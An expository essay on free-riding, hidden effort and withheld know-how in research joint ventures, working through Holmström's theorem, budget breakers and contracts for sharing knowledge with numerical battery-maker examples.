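# Free-riding and effort in research joint ventures

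## What members of a research joint venture owe one another, and how they can hold back

In a research joint venture, two or more independent firms carry out research together and share the results. Firms form these ventures to share costs that none of them would bear alone, to avoid running the same experiments twice and to combine skills that no single member has. *The free-rider problem and the optimal duration of research joint ventures* (Miyagiwa, Sissoko and Song, 2015) gives another reason. Rivals eventually copy a successful innovation, so a firm that paid for all the research would keep only part of the innovation's value. A venture makes the firms that would benefit pay in advance. Such ventures are common. Eureka, a European programme for cross-border research, produced 1,716 of them between 1985 and 2004. The 1,543 commercial ones that Miyagiwa and colleagues examined had about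 five members and lasted about three and a half years on average.

Members of a research joint venture agree on terms before the research starts. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, call this ex ante cooperation. In ex post cooperation, one firm does the research alone and sells licences afterwards. A licence covers something that already exists, while members of a venture exchange promises of future work. Chip makers and carmakers have long faced the question of how far firms keep those promises, and the companies that develop the most capable AI models would face it too if they tried to staff safety research together.

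Economists use "moral hazard" for the temptation to do less than promised when others cannot see or prove what one did. A member free-rides when it gives in to that temptation and takes its share of the joint results while contributing less than its part. Free-riding need not involve bad faith. Fonti, Maoret and Whitbred (2017), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Party Alliances*, a study of a 40-member research consortium, apply the term to any withholding of effort, including by members who feel little attachment to the venture or see no custom of working hard for it. They also distinguish "offensive" defection, in which a member holds back because the venture is doing well without it, from "defensive" defection, in which a member holds back because the venture is doing badly, perhaps because others are not doing their part, and it does not want to bear the burden for everyone. The two look the same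 from outside, which is a problem because a threat that might make the first member work harder could easily confirm the second member's fears.

### The bargain and its forms

Most of what members owe one another comes from their own contract. Competition law adds some duties, because rivals who work together risk breaking the general ban on agreements that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), research agreements that meet certain conditions are automatically exempt from that ban. To qualify, an agreement must give all parties full access to the final results, including any patents and know-how, as soon as these become available. If the parties do not plan to exploit the results jointly, each must also give the others access to any know-how it already held that is essential for using the results. It may charge for this, but not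 so much that the fee effectively blocks access. The UK Government's *The Competition Act 1998 (Research and Development Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022* (2022) contains very similar conditions. A European venture that fails the EU conditions may still be lawful, but it needs an individual assessment.

These duties mostly concern a venture's results. The Commission accepts that partners may contribute unequally, allows one to compensate another for the difference, and lets them divide the research as they see fit. A member that did little therefore has the same right of access to the results as one that did a lot, unless their agreement requires it to pay.

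The European and British rules recognise the same three ways of doing joint research. Suppose two battery makers want a safer electrolyte, the fluid that carries charge inside a cell. They could set up a central laboratory and staff it with secondees, employees each firm lends for a time. They could divide the tasks, with one firm working on the fluid and the other on the electrodes, each in its own building, and swap findings. Or they could pool money and hire a university or a contract laboratory to do the work.

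Large ventures mix these forms. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers founded in 1987, ran its own facility with some staff on loan from members. According to Katz and Ordover, it also spent almost a third of its $240 million budget for 1990 on research by outside suppliers of equipment and materials.

Partners choose the legal form separately. Sampson (2004), in *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances*, compares the equity joint venture, a separate company that the partners own together, with cooperation under a contract alone. Partners can set up a joint team under either form. The company can have its own managers and payroll, and it can own whatever the partners put into it until they dissolve it. Under a contract alone, each partner usually stays in charge of the work on its own premises.

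### Three ways to hold back

Suppose the battery makers choose the central laboratory, and each promises ten chemists. One firm's best electrolyte chemist is six months from finishing a cell for the firm's own next product. The firm can keep her on that project and send ten other qualified chemists without breaking the agreement. In *On the Antitrust Treatment of Production Joint Ventures*, Shapiro and Willig (1990) warned, in words that Miyagiwa and colleagues quote, that a firm might send "its less able personnel" or keep its best technology to itself.

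The second half of that warning concerns know-how, the useful knowledge that a firm holds privately and can choose whether to share. Some of the most valuable know-how is about failure. Suppose one of the battery makers learned three years ago that a promising additive corrodes the casing after a few hundred charges. If the joint laboratory now decides to test that additive, and the firm's secondees keep quiet or were never told about the problem, the venture loses a season of work. The partners can also miss out on findings made during the venture, if a researcher takes a good idea back to the parent firm before writing it up for them.

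Firms can shirk shared tasks most easily when each works in its own facilities. For example, a partner that has agreed to test forty formulations might run the tests on old equipment, only when its own projects leave time, and then report, perhaps truthfully, that none of the formulations worked.

A firm held to one kind of contribution can hold back on another. If the contract fixes the number of chemists, the firm can send less able ones. If the partners insist on a particular star chemist, the firm can tell her what not to discuss. This is one reason to be wary of any remedy that targets only one kind of contribution.

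We know much less about how often firms do any of this than about how they could. Miyagiwa and colleagues write that members "are known to" contribute less than their agreements stipulate, but they cite an article by Shapiro and Willig that is mainly about joint production. The argument is plausible and widely repeated, though it would take separate evidence to show how often firms hold back.

### What partners can see and what they can prove

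Conduct is observable if the partners can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court or an arbitrator. A contract can depend only on verifiable conduct. Much of what matters in research is observable to close colleagues but can't be proved to anyone else, so firms can't simply write the missing effort into the contract.

After three months in the same laboratory, everyone knows which secondees are good. But to win a claim over poor ones, the disappointed partner would have to show that the other firm employed somebody better, that it could have spared that person, and that "suitably qualified" meant more than the people it sent. Contracts therefore tend to specify things an outsider can check. In one joint development agreement Sampson cites, the chip companies ST Microelectronics and Benchmarq each promised to "commit no less than 5 employees" to a joint team, which an arbitrator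 can easily verify. In another of her examples, Sumitomo, a Japanese metals company, promised not to recall an employee it had sent to a joint venture without the consent of the venture's president and of the employee. That is also easy to check, and it protects the venture from losing a good researcher halfway through, but it does nothing to make Sumitomo send a good one in the first place.

Partners often cannot see what know-how is being withheld, and they cannot easily ask for something they do not know exists. The legal duty to share has a related gap, because European and British rules count information as know-how only if it is secret, useful and described fully enough for someone to verify that it is secret and useful. A written process recipe qualifies, but a chemist's sense of which mixtures are worth trying, or her memory of an old dead end, probably does not until somebody writes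 it down, and her firm decides whether that happens. Katz and Ordover remark that firms showing an invention to a possible buyer cannot easily take the information back. Disclosure to a partner is similarly hard to reverse, and this gives a firm in doubt good reason to wait.

When partners work on their own premises, neither can see how hard the other is working, and the results reveal little about it because research often fails even when everyone works hard. Suppose a project has a 50 per cent chance of success if both partners work hard and a 40 per cent chance if one of them shirks. It then fails 50 per cent of the time in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. A partner who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the other would shirk should, after a failure, raise that estimate to only about 55 per cent. That is too little evidence to win damages or even to justify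 breaking with the partner. According to Miyagiwa and colleagues, free-riding is especially acute in research because inputs cannot be verified and outcomes depend partly on luck.

Free-riding is a bigger problem in ventures with more members. When two firms work together, each knows whom to suspect of slacking and can respond by reducing its own effort. Fonti and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Zeng and Chen, point out that members of a large consortium may not be able to tell who did what, and that one member's retaliation has little influence on the group. Retaliation also harms the members who did their share.

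Partners can put conduct that a court can verify into a contract and sue if the contract is broken. If they can see that a partner is slacking but cannot prove it, they can still, for example, walk out or refuse the next project. If they cannot see slacking at all, they have to give the other firm a reason to work hard unwatched.

Katz and Ordover worry less than most about moral hazard among members. They note that firms can monitor spending on research more easily than they can measure its results, especially when a separate, jointly run body does the work, and they conclude that moral hazard will not be serious where all members agree on the direction of research. Their argument is most convincing for pooled money, since one member's dollar is worth as much as another's. It is weaker for people and know-how, because a firm can meet its quota with less able staff or less useful knowledge.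 Agreement on direction is also a demanding condition. *Business-Science Research Collaboration under Moral Hazard*, a theoretical paper on partnerships between companies and scientists, considers partners who may want different research done, and examines how the choice of project can induce effort that no contract can specify.

### Why rivals are not ordinary teammates

IESE Insight's *Preventing free-riding*, a business school's summary of the study by Fonti and colleagues, introduces free-riding with the familiar example of a school project in which one pupil lets the others do the work and still enjoys the reward. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the pupil only wants to save effort and doesn't want the others to do badly.

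How much a member wants a research joint venture to succeed depends on whom it shares the results with. A firm may hold back if its partner is a rival. If two battery makers jointly develop a better electrolyte, both can use it, so each faces a stronger competitor. Katz and Ordover consider the extreme case, in which firms sell identical products and compete hard on price. A cost saving that all of them share then lowers the price by the same amount, so customers get the whole gain and the firms have no reason to do the research. Few markets are that competitive, and the effect weakens as products become more distinct. It reverses when the partners' products complement each other, since a firm that makes electric motors benefits from a better battery.

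Rivalry discourages firms from sharing know-how more than other contributions, because a disclosure can help the partner outside the joint project. According to Katz and Ordover, Harrigan's work on joint ventures observed that a firm that believes it is the stronger partner may be reluctant to show a rival what it can do. In *To Reveal or Not to Reveal*, Rosenkranz analyses firms that first decide whether to cooperate and disclose, and then compete for a patent. If a firm that discloses alone gives something away, non-cooperation is always an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by disclosing when the other does not. In her model, cooperation can also occur when little know-how leaks.

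Low effort in a venture of rivals is not always free-riding, however. Katz and Ordover show that competitors who set their research budgets together may prefer to spend less than they would if they set them separately, because each one's spending hurts the others. Members who all agree to do little may be cheating their customers, but they are not cheating one another.

Free-riding inside a venture also differs from spillovers to outsiders, because a free-riding member has promised to contribute and then holds back part of what it owes. Spillovers raise the question of why firms join at all, since outsiders can use the results without promising anything.

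Such incentive problems can also keep joint ventures from forming. *Moral Hazard and the Internal Organization of Joint Research*, a theoretical study of two entrepreneurs choosing between separate projects and a joint one, finds that these problems make joint projects rarer, because a joint project must then offer more value or more synergy to be worthwhile. Research on existing ventures misses this damage because it leaves out the ventures that firms discussed but never started.

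### Five answers

Scholars disagree about what, if anything, prevents free-riding. Some hold that it is built into joint research, because each member bears the full cost of its own effort, shares the gain with the others and knows that nobody can check. Contract theorists reply that well-designed payments can change these incentives, and d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet give conditions under which transfers between partners secure both efficient sharing of knowledge and efficient effort afterwards. Others, including Sampson, think contracts will always have gaps, and that where the gaps are dangerous, partners need a jointly owned company or a clear right to decide. Another group argues that a partner that learns something for its own business has a reason to send good people and work hard, though it may also leave once it has learned what it came for. Still others expect firms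 to cooperate because they will need one another again, which Katz and Ordover suggest may explain why the members of a Japanese chip consortium of the 1970s showed no sign of holding back. Much of this disagreement is about facts. If little knowledge passes between partners, the hope of learning and the fear of leakage both matter less than their advocates suppose. If firms send strong researchers when no clause obliges them to, those who think free-riding is built in are wrong about the contribution that matters most. The case for contracts depends heavily on whether anyone can measure and prove what each member contributed.

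## The view that free-riding is built into joint research

Free-riding is older than research joint ventures. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. Anyone can weigh the cargo at the end of the day, but the weight does not show how hard either man worked. A man who takes it easy gets all the benefit of his extra rest but bears only part of the resulting loss in pay. Alchian and Demsetz thought that teams deal with this by having someone who watches the others, can replace them, and has a good reason to watch closely because he keeps whatever is left after paying them.

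Two battery makers with a joint laboratory face the same problem as the loaders, but they have no boss. They can see whether the new electrolyte works, but not whose effort made it work. Neither is likely to let its rival act as boss, with the power to replace its chemists and keep the profits.

### Holmström's theorem

Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) contains the best-known argument that a team cannot do without a boss, however cleverly it divides its earnings. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), spell out the assumptions and fill the gaps in the original proof.

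Each team member chooses how much effort to make. More effort by any member raises output smoothly, with no element of luck, but costs that member more. Members care only about their pay and this cost, and they work together only once. They can see the team's total output but not each other's effort, so pay can depend only on the total. The sharing rule, the formula that divides the output, can be as complicated as the members like and can include fines. But payments minus fines must exactly equal the team's output, a condition economists call budget balance.

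Effort is efficient when it maximizes output minus everyone's effort costs. Holmström proved that no budget-balanced sharing rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium. Under any such rule, at least one member does better by working less or more than the efficient amount when all the others work efficiently.

At the efficient level of effort, one more unit costs a member exactly what it adds to output. A member will work up to that level only if its own pay rises by the full amount its effort adds. But if output rises by 1, paying each of the n members 1 more would take n in total, and the team has only 1 more to distribute.

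Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. A team might prefer a rule with a cliff, such as paying nothing below some target, and the full proof covers those rules too. Suppose output falls slightly short. Nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each member who could have caused the shortfall. Each of them would have saved about as much in effort as the team lost in output, so total pay must fall by about n times the loss. Output has fallen by only the loss itself, so the rest of the money has to leave the team.

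### What free-riding costs

The theorem establishes that there is a problem but not how large it is, which a numerical example can show. Suppose each unit of effort adds 10 to the value of the joint results, effort e costs the firm that makes it e²/2, and n identical firms split the value equally. The last unit of effort costs about e, so efficient effort is 10, where the cost of one more unit equals the value it adds. A firm that receives only 10/n for each unit of effort stops at 10/n.

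With two firms, each should choose an effort of 10 but actually chooses 5. If both chose 10, the results would be worth 200, and each firm would receive 100 at a cost of 50, keeping 50. If one firm drops to 5 while its partner stays at 10, each receives 75. The firm that dropped has a cost of 12.5 and keeps 62.5, while its partner still has a cost of 50 and keeps 25. When both drop to 5, each keeps 37.5, which is less than the 50 it would have kept if both had chosen 10.

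For n firms, the share of the possible surplus that they achieve is (2n − 1)/n².

| Members | Effort each member chooses (efficient: 10) | Share of possible surplus achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 75% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 44% |
| 5 | 2 | 36% |
| 10 | 1 | 19% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 5% |

Five is about the average size of the commercial Eureka ventures, and 40 is the size of the consortium that Fonti and colleagues studied. The last row is not a forecast for that consortium, because large ventures collect much of what they need as membership fees, which anyone can check, and the formula covers only effort that nobody can see. The direction of the result is robust, though. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, likewise found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when only joint output is visible.

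Unequal shares don't help here. If one of the two firms took 70 per cent, it would raise its effort to 7, but the other would cut its effort to 3. Together they would achieve 71 per cent of the surplus, instead of the 75 per cent they achieve with equal shares.

The example also shows that a venture can suffer from free-riding and still be well worth having. Suppose the 10 consists of 5 that each firm earns by using the result in its own products. A firm working alone, without its rival's results, would also choose an effort of 5 and would be left with 12.5. In the venture it uses both firms' results and is left with 37.5. Each firm therefore gains 25 from sharing, even though neither works harder than it would have alone. Someone who holds that free-riding is built in expects joint research to fall short of what the partners promised one another, but can still consider it worthwhile.

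### When the partners are rivals

This changes if effort in the venture strengthens a competitor. Let h be the profit a firm loses elsewhere for each unit of effort it contributes. The firm now gains 10/n − h from a unit of effort, and it chooses that same amount of effort. With two firms, each chooses 3 instead of 5 when h = 2, and nothing when h = 5. With four firms, effort reaches zero at h = 2.5, because each firm's share of the gain is smaller.

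Whether this makes free-riding worse depends on who gets the lost profit. If both battery makers get a better electrolyte and then cut their prices, the lost profit goes to customers. Each unit of effort by either firm then reduces each firm's profit by h, so at h = 2 the pair's best effort falls from 10 to 6. They choose 3 and still achieve 75 per cent of the smaller surplus. At h = 5 there is no surplus left, and the two firms would agree to make no effort.

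The lost profit may instead go to the partner, for example when a firm reveals a trick that helps its rival win customers in another market. Because this only transfers profit between the firms, the pair would still like each firm to choose 10. At h = 2 they now achieve only 51 per cent of the possible surplus, and at h = 5 they achieve none of it, although every unit of effort would have added 10 to their joint profits. This second case seems more worrying to me.

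Economists who leave hidden effort out of their models also find that rivalry matters. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, concluded that industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when members compete little in the product market and when the agreements cover basic research rather than development. Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2024), in *Research Joint Ventures*, compare a joint venture with two firms researching independently. An independent firm can escape competition if it alone innovates, but partners in a venture cannot, since both receive whatever it discovers. The venture therefore makes innovation less likely unless competition is soft or outside finance is so expensive that the money saved by avoiding duplicate projects pays for new ones. This loss of innovation does not come from free-riding, because the model assumes that the venture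 chooses the research that maximises the partners' joint profit.

### Agency problems inside joint projects

Other economists put hidden effort at the centre of the analysis, including Choi (1993) in *Cooperative R&D with moral hazard* and Morasch (1995) in *Moral hazard and optimal contract form for R&D cooperation*. *Due diligence, research joint ventures, and incentives to innovate* (Fabrizi and Lippert, 2011) also looks at effort inside each firm, which has to give the researchers it employs a reason to make that effort.

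In the model, two rival firms each have an owner and one researcher. The owners can run separate projects or put both researchers in a joint laboratory. If only one of the separate projects succeeds, the firm that ran it has a monopoly. If both succeed, or if a joint project succeeds, the firms compete and each earns a fraction of the monopoly profit. The owners cannot see effort, so they pay a bonus for success. They cannot fine a researcher for failure. In the joint laboratory, they can tell whether the project succeeded but not which researcher was responsible.

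Suppose, for example, that a monopoly is worth 40 and two competing firms earn 20 each. A researcher bears a cost of 50e² to succeed with probability e. In the common laboratory the researchers coordinate perfectly, so their probabilities add up. If the owners could see effort and pay for it directly, the joint project would succeed 80 per cent of the time and earn each firm 8, against 5.6 from separate projects. When they can pay only for success, the joint project succeeds 20 per cent of the time and earns each firm 2, against 3.3 from separate projects, so the owners would keep their researchers apart and lose the benefits of coordination.

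A researcher in the joint laboratory collects the bonus even when the other firm's researcher did the work. Each bit of extra effort therefore costs the owners more, and they pay for less of it. With these numbers, a monopoly worth more than about 166 outweighs this drawback and makes the joint project the better choice again. More generally, Fabrizi and Lippert find that owners prefer joint research when both the monopoly profit and the synergies are high.

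Owners also often depend on their researchers to tell them whether the synergies exist. Fabrizi and Lippert show that researchers who will have to do the work may withhold this information. Owners respond best by weakening incentives in low-value joint projects and in high-value separate ones, so they lose some innovation in both.

Partners can also avoid the team problem by sharing a project but giving all the work to one firm's research unit. Lippert (2005) considers this option in *Essays in Industrial Organization*, which includes a version of *Moral Hazard and the Internal Organization of Joint Research*. It saves fixed costs but gives up the synergies between the two units. Lippert finds that, compared with what would be best for society, firms too rarely choose projects that use those synergies.

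### Putting the work off

So far each firm has chosen its effort once. Real projects last for years, and a partner can also free-ride by waiting. If the other firm makes the breakthrough this month, the partner won't need to do the work next month.

Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, study partners who cannot see one another's effort and do not know how long their project will take or whether it will succeed. The partners work less than they should, and later. Their effort dwindles as time passes without success, though it never stops. The more partners there are, the longer success takes. In an earlier version, also titled *Collaborating*, Hörner and Bonatti (2009) name research joint ventures as one of the model's uses. They add that success also takes longer when the partners differ or when they cannot divide the tasks, and that it comes sooner when the tasks are done one after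 another.

Bonatti and Hörner find that deadlines help. A partner that waits is counting on being able to do the work later if it has to, and a deadline takes that option away. More surprisingly, they find that better monitoring does not necessarily help.

What partners learn from failure helps explain why. Suppose two firms think there is a 50 per cent chance that their approach can work. If it can, they have a 30 per cent chance of a breakthrough in a month when both work hard and a 15 per cent chance when only one does. If both work for a month without success, they should lower their estimate that the approach can work to 41 per cent. If only one works, the failure is weaker evidence and the estimate should fall only to 46 per cent. Now suppose one firm secretly takes the month off. Its partner believes that both worked, becomes discouraged and does less. If the partner had seen the other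 firm idling, it would have stayed more hopeful and worked harder the next month. So a firm can gain more by idling openly than secretly, at least when its partner responds to the evidence about the project and doesn't retaliate.

Deadlines also have drawbacks. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) models partners that each know privately whether their own part has succeeded. In the model, partners that have not succeeded free-ride while the deadline is far away, and those that have succeeded hide it when the deadline is close so that the others keep working. A deadline also has to be believable. If two firms are a month from a working cell when the deadline passes, both will want to extend it, and if they expect this from the start, the deadline will do little to hurry them.

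### An outsider to take the penalty

Holmström's theorem depends on the team keeping all of its output. If the members are willing to give some of it up when they fall short, the free-riding problem disappears, at least in theory. In the two-firm example, each firm could receive 100 if the results are worth 200 and nothing if they are worth any less. If both firms work at 10, each is left with 50, but if one slacks even slightly, neither receives anything. The same penalty deters both, so nobody needs to know who was at fault.

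But the contract need not lead both firms to do their proper part. If one firm expects the other to choose an effort of only 6, its best reply is to choose 14, since an effort that costs 98 is still worth making for a payment of 100. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that such contracts can have other equilibria, in which some members work too little or too much.

Rasmusen also describes a more basic weakness, which is that once output has fallen short, every member would rather cancel the contract and share the output than throw it away. Members who foresee this have no reason to fear the penalty. To make the threat credible, they need an outsider, whom economists call a budget breaker, who receives the output if it is too low and will therefore insist on the contract.

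The outsider then profits from the team's failure. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) showed that this creates moral hazard, because the outsider can gain by bribing a member to slack. In the two-firm example, suppose one firm cuts its effort from 10 to 9.9. The results are now worth 199, all of which goes to the outsider. The outsider can pay that firm 100, as much as it would have earned honestly, for slightly less work, and keep 99. The other firm has spent 50 and gets nothing. Eswaran and Kotwal offer this as a reason why active monitoring is much more common than budget breaking, even though budget breaking would save the cost of supervision.

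Some think the problem can be overcome. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, identified when an outsider could cheat and designed a way of paying the outsider that removes the incentive to do so. But the partners would still have to trust the outsider's judgement of what their results are worth, and an early research result rarely has an obvious price.

Joint research makes budget breaking harder still, because a failed project leaves nothing to confiscate. Suppose again that a project succeeds 50 per cent of the time if both firms work and 40 per cent of the time if one shirks, and that shirking saves a firm $1 million. To deter shirking, each firm has to be $10 million better off after success than after failure. If success is worth $15 million, an equal split gives each firm only $7.5 million. Each would have to leave a $2.5 million deposit with the outsider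 and lose it whenever the project failed, which would be half the time even if both firms worked. The outsider could pay them in advance for the risk, but it would still gain $5 million each time the project failed. I doubt many rivals would sign such a contract.

### Partnerships that escape the theorem

The theorem also has exceptions that require no outsider. Legros and Matthews (1993) identified exactly which partnerships can reach full efficiency while keeping all of their output. Miller (1997) restates their condition in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*. Take any possible shortfall in output, and add up the effort cost that each member would save by causing it alone. Efficiency is possible if the output lost is always at least as large as this total. The worked example fails the condition, because if the results are worth 199 instead of 200, the team loses 1 while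 the two firms' potential savings add up to almost 2.

Strongly complementary work can meet the condition. Suppose one battery maker develops the electrolyte, the other develops the electrode, and neither part is any use without an equally good counterpart. Let the results be worth 20 times the smaller of the two efforts. If both firms choose 10, the results are worth 200, as before. But if one firm drops to 9, the value now falls by 20 instead of 10. Under an equal split, that firm bears half of the loss, which is enough to deter it, so both firms have reason to choose 10 if each expects the other to. If each expects the other to do less, however, it will do less too. This exception suggests that free-riding should be less of a problem for partners with different skills than for partners who could each do the whole job.

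Partnerships in which members choose among a few fixed levels of effort can usually avoid free-riding too. Suppose each firm sends either its full team or nobody, and the results are worth 100 less without one firm's team and 80 less without the other's. The size of the shortfall then shows which firm stayed away, so the rule can fine that firm and pay its partner. Research rarely offers such clear evidence, because firms can hold back a little as well as a lot, and luck also affects the size of any shortfall.

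Legros and Matthews show that many partnerships that cannot reach full efficiency can come close to it if one partner occasionally slacks on purpose. In the two-firm example, the second firm always chooses 10, while the first chooses 10 most of the time but, at random, does nothing one time in a hundred. The results are then worth either 200 or 100. If they are worth less than 100, the second firm must have slacked, because the first cannot cause so large a shortfall alone. The contract can therefore make the second firm pay the first a fine in that case. For all other outcomes, the first firm receives its cost of effort plus a fixed sum, so it is content to follow the plan.

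The venture now achieves 99.5 per cent of the possible surplus. But the second firm can be caught slacking only when the first firm is idle, so the fine has to be about 2,460, more than twelve times what the results are worth when both firms work. If the first firm is idle one time in ten, a fine of about 213 is enough, and the venture achieves 95 per cent of the possible surplus. Legros and Matthews find that only the amount the partners can afford to pay limits how close they come to full efficiency. They also point out that the payments partners make in equilibrium are not arbitrarily large, because a firm that keeps to the agreement never pays the fine.

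That reassurance holds only if luck doesn't affect output. In research, an honest firm could face the fine because an experiment failed. Legros and Matsushima (1991) give the exact condition under which a partnership with uncertain output can be efficient, so luck does not rule out efficiency in principle, but it makes a contract with ruinous fines much less attractive.

Rasmusen's own solution relies on risk aversion. When output falls short under the contract, either one randomly chosen member is punished and the others share the money, or everyone is punished except one randomly chosen winner. All the money stays within the team, and members will work to avoid the lottery if they are sufficiently averse to risk or can bear large enough punishments. That may describe individuals with their savings at stake, but it is a poor description of a large company with dozens of projects.

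Miller's exception is more relevant to a shared laboratory, where colleagues see one another at work. Suppose there are at least three partners, and one can see what one of the others does. The observer reports whether that partner did its part, and the sharing rule depends on both the report and total output. After a bad report, the observed partner loses its whole share, and part of the money goes to partners who neither slacked nor made the report. Miller proves that this can restore full efficiency without an outsider or unlimited fines, even if the observer can't prove anything to a court. The report doesn't help when there are only two partners, because money taken from one must go to the other, who could then gain by slacking and blaming its partner.

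So free-riding is less firmly built into joint research than Holmström's theorem implies, provided that somebody can see who is working and has no reason to lie about it. Rivals often do have a reason to lie. When everyone has worked efficiently, Miller's rule pays the observer the same amount whatever it reports. An observer with no stake in the others' fortunes therefore gains nothing by lying, but a competitor that benefited even slightly from a partner's loss would do better to accuse that partner falsely.

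## The view that contracts can make partners reveal what they know

A firm that works hard in a joint laboratory can still keep its most useful know-how to itself. Its partner could offer to pay for the know-how, but buyers cannot tell what knowledge is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. *The Economics of Knowledge*, a review of the theoretical literature, points out that sellers who reveal their knowledge to prove its value destroy their own market. Economists call this Arrow's paradox, after Kenneth Arrow.

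Contract theorists think partners can often get around the paradox by agreeing on terms before anyone reveals anything. Suppose one of the battery makers knows that a promising additive corrodes the casing. Warning the joint laboratory would raise the chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent. Success is worth 100, which the firms split equally, so the warning is worth 10 to each. But the partner would also drop the additive from its own products, which would shift 15 of profit to it from the first firm. The first firm would therefore lose 5 by giving the warning, while its partner would gain 25.

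Without a payment, the firm has reason to stay silent, even though the warning would make the pair 20 better off. Any fee between 5 and 25 makes disclosure worthwhile for both, and with a fee of 15 each gains 10.

The partners could also make the fee due only if the project succeeds. A fee of 25 would then be worth 15 on average, and the partner would not have to pay in advance. But success would bring the partner 25 instead of 50, so it would have less reason to work. Paying for knowledge in this way can therefore make free-riding on effort worse.

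### Paying for knowledge without weakening effort

Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington (1991), in *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures*, asked whether simple fees can secure both full disclosure and efficient effort. In their model, firms first choose how much know-how to share. Each firm then does its own research, which either succeeds or fails, and nobody else can see how much effort it makes. Finally, the firms compete on price. The model assumes that firms' knowledge differs only in level, so a firm can learn only from a better-informed one. Members of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American consortium dating from 1982, similarly shared basic knowledge while keeping their own research programmes.

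The firm that reveals the most becomes the leader, and the others are followers. The leader never pays a fee. If exactly one follower succeeds, it pays the leader part of the innovation's value. If several succeed, one of them, chosen at random, gets the right to use the innovation and pays the leader its full value. The rest must leave their inventions unused.

Bhattacharya and colleagues show that effort is efficient if a lone successful follower pays the innovation's value multiplied by each firm's efficient chance of success. Suppose an innovation is worth 100 to either of two firms if it sells alone, but nothing if both sell it, because they compete the profit away. Achieving a chance p of success costs a firm 75p². Once both firms have the leader's knowledge, the efficient chance of success is 40 per cent for each. A higher chance would not be worth the cost, because a firm's success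 adds nothing when the other firm also succeeds.

The fee is then 40, which leaves the follower with 60 if it succeeds, just enough to make it aim for a 40 per cent chance of success. The follower keeps its 60 even if the leader has also succeeded, because the leader prefers to stay out of the market rather than destroy the profit from which the follower pays the fee. The leader's success therefore matters to it only when the follower fails, which happens 60 per cent of the time, and this gives the leader the right incentive as well. On average, the leader earns 28 and the follower 12.

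The licence fee solves the effort problem, but the leader may still prefer to hide what it knows. Suppose the follower cannot succeed without the leader's knowledge. The leader then faces no competition if it hides that knowledge, and earns about 33, compared with 28 if it shares. Sharing would earn the two firms 40 between them, but raising the licence fee to give the leader more of that would weaken the follower's effort.

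Bhattacharya and colleagues solve this with an entry fee, which followers pay for the right to do the research, whether or not they succeed. An entry fee of 12 takes all of the follower's expected profit and raises the leader's to 40. It does not change how hard the follower works, because the follower owes it either way. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that the two fees together always produce full disclosure and efficient effort, provided the leader can also limit how many firms take part. They admit that charging rivals for permission to do research looks anticompetitive.

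If entry fees are impossible, licence fees alone are sometimes enough. In a venture of N firms, they are enough if each firm's efficient chance of success would be at least 1/N even with the poorest knowledge (50 per cent for two firms, 20 per cent for five). Licence fees also tend to work well in large ventures, because several followers are likely to succeed at once and the leader collects the innovation's full value. They fail when valuable knowledge is rare and firms without it have little chance of success, as in the two-firm example. These are also cases in which partners have the most to gain from disclosure.

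### Bargaining over an unknown amount of knowledge

Bhattacharya and colleagues looked for the contract that an impartial planner would choose. Real partners have to bargain, and the one that wants the knowledge may not know how much the other has. In *Bargaining and Sharing Innovative Knowledge*, d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet (2000) analysed this problem for two firms racing for a patent. The better-informed firm can reveal all, some or none of its extra knowledge, and its rival pays a licence fee only if it wins the race.

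Suppose the patent is worth 100 and both firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. Working alone, the better-informed firm would take three years and four months on average to make the invention, and its rival would take ten years. If they race without sharing, the better-informed firm's expected profit is 60 and its rival's is 20. If the better-informed firm reveals everything it knows, the invention is likely to arrive sooner, and their combined expected profit rises from 80 to about 86. Any licence fee between 40 and about 53, which the rival pays only if it wins the patent, leaves both firms at least as well off as they would be without sharing.

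Because the rival does not know the size of the lead, the contract needs a scale of fees that rises with how much knowledge the first firm reveals. At the lowest acceptable scale, the fee is 40 for knowledge as good as the first firm's and 25 for knowledge that would let a firm working alone succeed in five years on average. The first firm can still expect 60 if it reveals everything, but only about 58 if it reveals just the five-year knowledge, because full disclosure raises both the fee and the chance that the rival wins and has to pay it.

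d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that, however the partners divide the gain from sharing, there is a scale of fees that makes full disclosure the informed firm's best choice. Who gets the gain depends on who makes the offers. If the informed firm makes them, it can take the whole gain. More surprisingly, an uninformed rival that makes the offers can take the whole gain too. It proposes the lowest acceptable scale, and the other firm reveals everything but is no better off than if it had kept quiet. A firm that expected such terms would have less reason to acquire know-how in the first place, but the model takes each firm's initial knowledge as given.

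It also matters that the rival owes the fee only if it wins. D'Aspremont and colleagues find that if the rival owed the fee regardless, a firm with a large lead might reveal only part of what it knows.

### Hiding and faking

Both models assume that a firm can hide knowledge but cannot fake it. d'Aspremont and colleagues defend this by arguing that a partner would easily detect an exaggerated claim. For example, if a firm claims to have a more accurate way of testing new techniques, its partner can try the method on synthetic samples.

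If firms could fake knowledge, the scale of fees in the patent race would no longer work. Suppose the informed firm has only the five-year knowledge. It can expect 50 if it reveals this honestly, but 56 if it passes the knowledge off as the better kind, because it then collects a fee of 40 instead of 25 whenever the rival wins. That leaves the rival expecting only 24, less than the 25 it would have had without a deal, so a rival that foresaw the deception would refuse to sign.

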